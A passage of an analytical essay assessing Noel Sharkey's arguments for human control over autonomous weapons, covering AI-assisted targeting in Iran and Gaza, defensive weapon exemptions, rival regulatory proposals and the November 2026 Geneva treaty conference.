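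Sharkey's main experimental evidence is a study by Mary Cummings of an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators at Level 3 were significantly less accurate. An army would also want to know how operators did when the computer was right. If it is usually right, people who follow it might still make fewer mistakes overall than people working alone.

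For Level 4 he cited the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. (He dated this to 2004, but it happened in 2003.)

The levels are also a cruder measure of control than the three conditions. A lieutenant at Level 3 who has an hour to decide and her own pictures of the target has more control than a frightened one at Level 1 who has ten seconds. In 2014 Sharkey said that whether Level 3 was acceptable depended on the time available, which fits his psychological argument better than his outright rejection of Level 3 in 2018.

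### Target lists in Iran and Gaza

In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military's Maven system suggested hundreds of targets, giving their coordinates and ranking them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting cited in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. This resembles Level 2, with the kind of ranking that Sharkey had called "particularly problematic" because operators tend to take the top item.

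American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations in Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written by a US Air Force officer. The first day's rate is about one target every 86 seconds. Many people work at once and planners prepare some targets long in advance, so people may have spent much longer than that on each target.

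Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026) set his remark beside an interview with Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group. She called the distinction between such software and an autonomous weapon "pretty superficial in practice", because people under pressure approve what the software recommends.

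The best-documented test is the Minab school strike, in which AI played a part, according to later reporting. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review had told Bloomberg by October. The outdated entry was still in the records, and Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes, and the specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. A UN mission counted 157 dead, fewer than the 168 in earlier official statements.

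Sharkey's complaint is that a person can make the final decision without being in control. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision, though the Pentagon had not published its findings when he spoke. Sharkey's complaint applies even if Petraeus is right.

A second account raises doubts about automation bias as the explanation. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". People who just deferred to computers would have heeded the alerts. If both accounts are true, staff accepted a computer's recommendation but ignored a computer's warning, and haste explains both better than misplaced trust does. Sharkey's condition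 about time to deliberate covers this case. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) says that an army cannot plead lack of time if it deliberately shortened the time itself.

In Gaza, approval seems to have been even more cursory. An Israeli officer who used Lavender, a program that marked people as suspected militants, told +972 Magazine that he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The blogger chorrocks quotes the interview in *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain* and adds that the only check was whether the target was male. This is formally Level 3 control but hardly different in practice from Level 5.

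Speed need not have this effect. CSIS points out that Maven's interface lets people check the labels AI puts on objects. If software saves an analyst three hours of searching, the analyst could spend one of them looking for a reason not to attack. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that armies deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

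Maven is not an autonomous weapon by Sharkey's definition. A treaty that banned only autonomous weapons would therefore not affect it, but one that imposed his three conditions would.

### Phalanx, MANTIS and the cusp

In 2023, Lord Grocott asked witnesses before the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee to name an existing weapon they would ban. Sharkey distinguished weapons by their targets. He accepts what he calls SARMO weapons, which sense and react to military objects. His examples were Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles, and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. "That is defensive. We need that protection," he said.

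Sharkey does not count the German MANTIS gun as an autonomous weapon when it only shoots down mortar shells. But he said the manufacturer mentions in its small print that the system can also work out where a shell came from. If MANTIS then fired back by itself, it would be attacking a place, perhaps in the middle of a village, without checking for civilians, and Sharkey would consider it an autonomous weapon. Firing back was his own extrapolation, because the small print as he described it covers only locating the mortar.

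Sharkey cited REDOWL, an American device that detects snipers by sound, as a real example of the danger. He said it could turn and shoot, but the army never deployed it because ricochets confused it and it might have fired on friendly soldiers.

Sharkey calls loitering munitions that hunt for enemy radars, such as the Harpy, "cusp" weapons. Like SARMO weapons, they attack military equipment, but they go looking for it and cannot check what the radar stands on. He did not say whether he would ban them.

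### Would his rules ban weapons that armies already accept?

For three decades, and largely without controversy, more than 30 militaries have used defensive weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. The abstract of *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes*, a talk at the University of Oxford, uses this to criticise the call for a ban. The objection succeeds against a ban on everything that meets the Red Cross definition, but it is weaker against Sharkey, who exempts most of these weapons. He explains in his 2014 footnote that they repeat a small set of actions in predictable, uncluttered places with very little risk to civilians, and that people watch them constantly and can shut them down.

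Even so, the exemption conflicts with his own levels. A shipboard gun that fires at an incoming missile unless someone stops it is at Level 4, which the 2018 paper rejects without exception. Nobody has time to deliberate about a missile that will arrive in seconds. Sharkey could best defend the exemption with his moral argument, since destroying an unmanned missile kills nobody and so requires no judgement about whether a person should die. But the Patriot, his own example of what goes wrong at Level 4, is also a defensive weapon, and it killed airmen in their aircraft. The exemption therefore has to depend on what is likely to be in the sky, not just on whether the weapon is called defensive.

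His conditions are harder to defend when applied to ordinary weapons used beyond the operator's sight. An artillery crew may fire at map coordinates ten miles away, and a submarine captain may launch a torpedo at a ship detected only by sound. Neither has "full" awareness of the target area, and nobody can call back a shell. Read literally, the conditions forbid attacks that the law has long allowed.

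Sharkey could reply that a forward observer can see the target for the gunner, and that little changes during a shell's short flight. The working paper supports this reply, because it requires full awareness "at the time of initiating a specific attack". That would allow observed artillery fire but not blind shelling, which he might be content to see banned. The abort condition would still have to mean stopping the next shell rather than one already in flight, or it would rule out almost every gun. His statement to the UN says "ideally" where his paper says "necessary", and "ideally" seems the wiser choice.

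Amoroso and Tamburrini think a single rule for all weapons would be either too lax or too strict, so they propose making Levels 1 and 2 the norm and letting states negotiate exceptions based on a weapon's mission, location and abilities. They would consider a human veto sufficient for Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS when used to defend against incoming fire. They thank Sharkey for his comments on the report, though he may not have agreed with all of it. The drawback of their approach is that governments could argue over each exception.

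### Moyes's alternative

Richard Moyes, Sharkey's fellow witness, starts from a similar definition but would regulate most of the weapons it covers. A commander would have to understand what will trigger the weapon and be able to limit how long and over what area it operates. The weapon's target profile, its stored description of a target, would have to be simple enough for the user to predict what the weapon will hit. Moyes would prohibit weapons that cannot meet these tests, such as those that keep learning new target profiles after activation.

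He would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Sentry guns on the Korean border can already do this, though he said nobody uses them that way. He told Lord Hamilton that he would still object if North Korea built an identical system. He compared such weapons to antipersonnel mines, which put the burden on civilians to stay out of the way. When another peer suggested that AI might make a safer mine, Moyes replied that the states negotiating the mine ban had rejected that kind of argument.

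Suppose a commander sends a weapon to hunt tanks for twenty minutes over five square miles of empty desert. Moyes could allow it, because the commander knows roughly what will happen. Sharkey's levels forbid it, because nobody considers each tank before the weapon strikes. Moyes's version is easier to apply to existing weapons and does not require anyone to watch a torpedo. But if autonomous weapons are wrong because they kill people whose deaths no human has considered, a tank's crew has the same complaint as a soldier on foot, and a rule about target profiles does not address it.

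The two men did not argue about this before the Lords, and Sharkey endorsed much of what Moyes said. When asked for a single recommendation to the government, Sharkey called for a ban on "very dangerous autonomous weapons systems", a phrase vague enough to fit either scheme.

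## What became of his warnings and of the treaty he asked for?

Sharkey's legal and moral arguments are about the people a weapon might kill, but he also has an argument about how wars start. In an interview for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, he said the threat to international security worried him most (Sharkey and Kanunnikova).

### How two careful programs could start a war

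Armies are interested in swarms, in which a few people command many cheap machines. Sharkey fears that swarms will set off accidental wars at borders that move too fast for anyone to stop. He said that "when two unknown algorithms meet, no one can predict what will happen". No army will tell a rival how its software works, so nobody can test the two sides' programs against each other beforehand.

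Suppose one country programs its patrol drones to treat a close approach as an attack, and its neighbour programs its drones to approach anything they cannot identify. Each rule is sensible by itself, and each army may have tested its own drones thoroughly, but together the rules produce a battle that neither government ordered.

In The Irish Times' *'Killer robots' are not science fiction*, Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its work for the Pentagon and joined the campaign, compared this to a stock market crash. Trading programs sometimes react to one another's sales until a price collapses within minutes. The exchange can then suspend trading, but nobody has the authority to halt both sides of a battle. Sharkey made a related point at the UN in August 2018, saying in a statement published by ICRAC that people now act as "fail-safes or circuit-breakers" who can double-check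 and reconsider an order, and that armies would lose this protection in a crisis, when they most need it.

This argument holds even if machines are good at recognising targets. Two swarms could follow the laws of war perfectly and still start a war, so the argument would stand even if robots behaved better than soldiers, as Ronald Arkin hopes they will.

Sharkey's related claim, that governments will use force more readily, is weaker. Remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger, so the claim is not specifically an argument against autonomy. Governments may also find restraint easier when they lose a machine rather than a person. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But that episode supports Sharkey's point about circuit-breakers,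 because a person had time to change his mind.

He also expects that once some states use the weapons, others will want them, and so will armed groups that don't care about killing civilians. He cited the 18 drones that overwhelmed the air defences of a Saudi oil plant in 2019. Those drones apparently flew to preset coordinates, so the attack shows the effect of using many drones rather than of autonomy. His broader worry about access has gained support from Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules. She said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can buy autonomous weapons or even build them. If she is right, a treaty between states would not solve the whole problem.

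### His claims about particular weapons

In June 2014 Sharkey told an audience in Copenhagen that no country had yet openly used fully autonomous aircraft, ships, submarines or tanks, according to Afri's *An International Ban on Killer Robots is needed now*. That was probably true of vehicles, but his list left out munitions that find their own targets. The American homing torpedo of 1943 was an autonomous weapon by the definition he adopted in 2018, so it was already too late to ban all such weapons before their first use.

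Sharkey's claim about the Russian T-14 tank has proved the least accurate. He told the Irish Times in 2019 that, according to military advisers, it looked "at least 10 years ahead of any other tank on the planet", and that the Russians were rushing to make it fully autonomous. Russia had planned to have 2,300 of the tanks by 2020 but built very few, and it kept them almost entirely out of the fighting in Ukraine. In March 2024 Sergei Chemezov, the head of the state arms group Rostec, said the T-14 was too expensive for the army. There is no reliable report of an autonomous T-14 in combat. Sharkey seems to have repeated an exaggeration, although he often warned that arms makers exaggerate what their machines can do.

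Sharkey was more careful about the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that it was "apparently fully autonomous", but admitted that he lacked evidence. In the best-known report, from March 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had "hunted down" retreating fighters using drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself, or that one had killed anybody, and the manufacturer says that an operator has to approve the attack.

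Sharkey told the same committee that Russia was different from other countries, which all promised human control. He said that the arms maker Kalashnikov had for years been openly testing a system that "learns targets and fires directly on them", and that it advertised two drones used in Ukraine, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet, as having such systems on board. But he quoted the company as saying only that the drones were good at acquiring and hitting targets, which is also true of many weapons with a human operator. Russia has used Lancets heavily, and their operators usually pick the target on a video feed. He added that Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar drone was "supposed to have fully autonomous modes". The Bayraktar can fly and land by itself, but a person fires its weapons, so it doesn't count as autonomous under Sharkey's own test of the critical functions.

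He claimed less about China. He said that developers there were moving towards swarms of small autonomous robots, but that it was very difficult to find out how far they had got. Chinese state companies have flown large swarms in demonstrations. These show that the drones can keep formation, but provide little evidence of whether they can find and attack an enemy who is hiding or jamming their signals.

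### What armies were using by late 2026

The wars of 2025 and 2026 provide better evidence than the brochures, but they don't settle the matter. NPR reported that semi-autonomous drones were killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and that humans remained in control, "albeit very remotely". It cited a UN finding that drones had caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan that year. These deaths are terrible, but they are evidence about remote killing rather than autonomous killing. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones that can strike independently have been used in combat in a few instances but not widely. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that campaigners name Ukraine and Gaza as places where armies have tested or used them.

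Perhaps the best-known case is Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. According to the Ukrainian security service, pilots flew the drones remotely, and software took over when a drone lost its signal. People had chosen the airfields and the kind of aircraft to hit, so much less was left to the software than with a weapon sent to hunt for soldiers in a town. Sharkey's rule of control by design would still forbid such a drone.

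Outsiders can rarely confirm such cases, because the same drone may have manual and automatic modes, and neither the wreckage nor a video of the explosion shows which was on. Even so, Sharkey's February 2013 forecast that the weapons would be available within a decade looks roughly right. The jamming of radio links helped bring this about, because it made drones that work without them more useful. Sharkey had put more emphasis on the military's enthusiasm for AI.

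### How much did one campaigner change?

British universities periodically submit accounts of their research's effects outside academia, and the results help determine their public funding. The University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* is one such account, covering August 2013 to 2020. It is the university's own case for Sharkey's influence, and several of its supporting testimonials are confidential.

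The university says that the campaign grew from 7 organisations to 172, in 65 countries. The 7 were the founders, but about 30 organisations attended the launch meeting in April 2013, so the growth was large but smaller than this comparison implies. The university also says that the number of states raising autonomous weapons in their UN General Assembly statements rose from 16 in 2013 to 37 in 2020. Its own yearly figures show that the number peaked at 49 in 2018 and then declined.

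The university's most important claim is that the decision in November 2013 to begin talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was largely due to Sharkey's campaigning since 2007 and to two reports by the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, for which he supplied evidence. Sharkey may well have had a great deal of influence. He was writing about killer robots five years before Human Rights Watch published its first report on them, and a Nobel laureate who led the campaign credited his research with providing "the inspiration and the evidence base". But Human Rights Watch had far more staff and better access to governments, and the special rapporteur had a UN mandate. Nobody can say whether the talks would still have begun in 2013 without Sharkey, or would have started a year or two later.

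The university also claims that his 2018 paper led to draft guiding principles for the weapons including meaningful human control. The principles that states adopted in 2019 refer to human responsibility and "human-machine interaction", but do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control".

His effect is easier to trace in fundraising and in Parliament. The campaign's leader told the university that Sharkey's presentations to potential donors had brought in significant sums, which helped campaigners from poorer countries attend UN meetings. In 2017 he gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence, which then asked him for a report on how different countries defined autonomous weapons. In 2018 the committee recommended that the Ministry of Defence change its unusual definition, but the ministry replied that it had no plans to do so. The committee's former chair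 credited Sharkey with making members aware of the problem.

### Britain's answer

When Sharkey returned to the Lords in June 2023, he complained that the British government had been saying for years that it did not need to support a prohibition because it would not develop autonomous weapons. He called this "extremely blinkered" because it ignored other countries. A treaty is meant to restrain other governments, and a promise about British weapons does nothing to restrain a less careful one.

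Paddy Walker, who gave evidence with Sharkey, said Russia was deciding the agenda, scope and pace of the CCW talks. He wanted to move the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Richard Moyes recommended that Britain support a General Assembly resolution that autumn. Sharkey agreed, and also asked Britain to show leadership by acknowledging the need for a prohibition.

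Britain voted for the resolution in December 2023, as Moyes had asked. The resolution, which passed by 152 votes to 4, directed the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The Lords committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, was published the same month. It urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and lead international efforts to regulate them. It did not call for the general ban that Sharkey wanted. The government declined to adopt a definition in its reply of February 2024.

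Britain had not moved towards Sharkey's position by late 2026. It did not join the 50 states that called for treaty negotiations that October, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the countries resisting binding rules in Geneva the following month.

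### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 member states hold a review conference about every five years, and campaigners saw the one that opened on 16 November 2026 as the moment to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed doing so. The 50-state group, led by Ireland, had a timetable of 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The Red Cross, Secretary-General António Guterres and Pope Leo XIV also wanted binding rules quickly. Halfway through the week, the campaign announced much wider support in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

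Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines. The EU diplomats said that South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules too. Support for binding rules was not always firm. France and Germany had joined the October appeal, but in Geneva France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

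In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the majority gave way. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, and his account of the drafts is the most detailed.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or else "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other instrument |
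| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The Russian head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The supporters feared going home with nothing, and at 4:30 on Saturday morning the conference announced a deal. A group of government experts will draw up the instrument by consensus and report back in 2028. States have not decided whether the instrument will be binding or prohibit anything, and any state can block a decision on either point. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the deal a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC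 (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The governments resisting a treaty give several reasons. The United States largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, it argued, much as Arkin does, that autonomous functions can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. Russia argued in 2017 that there were no working examples to discuss and that civilian and military robotics were hard to separate. Britain has long held that existing law is sufficient.

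Sharkey had a good reply to the claim about existing law. He told the Lords that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains no explicit requirement for a human to control a weapon, because its drafters took that for granted. Governments can therefore comply with every article and still disagree about how much control the law requires. The American claim about accuracy is harder to dismiss. If it is true, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, and the treaty's supporters have to show either that the gain in accuracy is unlikely or that something else outweighs it. Russia's argument has weakened as examples have appeared.

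In August 2018 Sharkey departed from his script to tell the delegates more bluntly that some of those present had "an interest in slowing down the move towards a ban" while they continued to develop the weapons quickly. He asked the others not to be "fooled or bullied" by arguments over definitions. The 2026 conference fits his description closely. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and a month later American diplomats asked for five more years of talks.

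That sequence does not prove bad faith. A government that believes autonomous weapons are lawful and useful will build them and oppose a ban without deceiving anyone, and the United States has stated its view openly. Support for a ban does not prove restraint either. In April 2018, according to Verdict, China joined the states calling for a prohibition, but its proposal covered only the use of the weapons, and it continued to develop military drones. Sharkey's charge is most convincing as a description of the effects of delay. Armies buy the weapons and train with them while the talks continue, so each year a ban would require them to give up more.

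Løvold thinks that states that want binding rules will now have to seek them outside the CCW. According to the University of Sheffield, the campaign was already looking by 2020 for a government to sponsor a treaty that would not need unanimous support. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel mines took that route in 1997 and got a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty could stigmatise autonomous weapons and bind most of the world's governments. It would do much less about the danger that worries Sharkey most, because the armies most likely to send swarms against each other would probably stay out.
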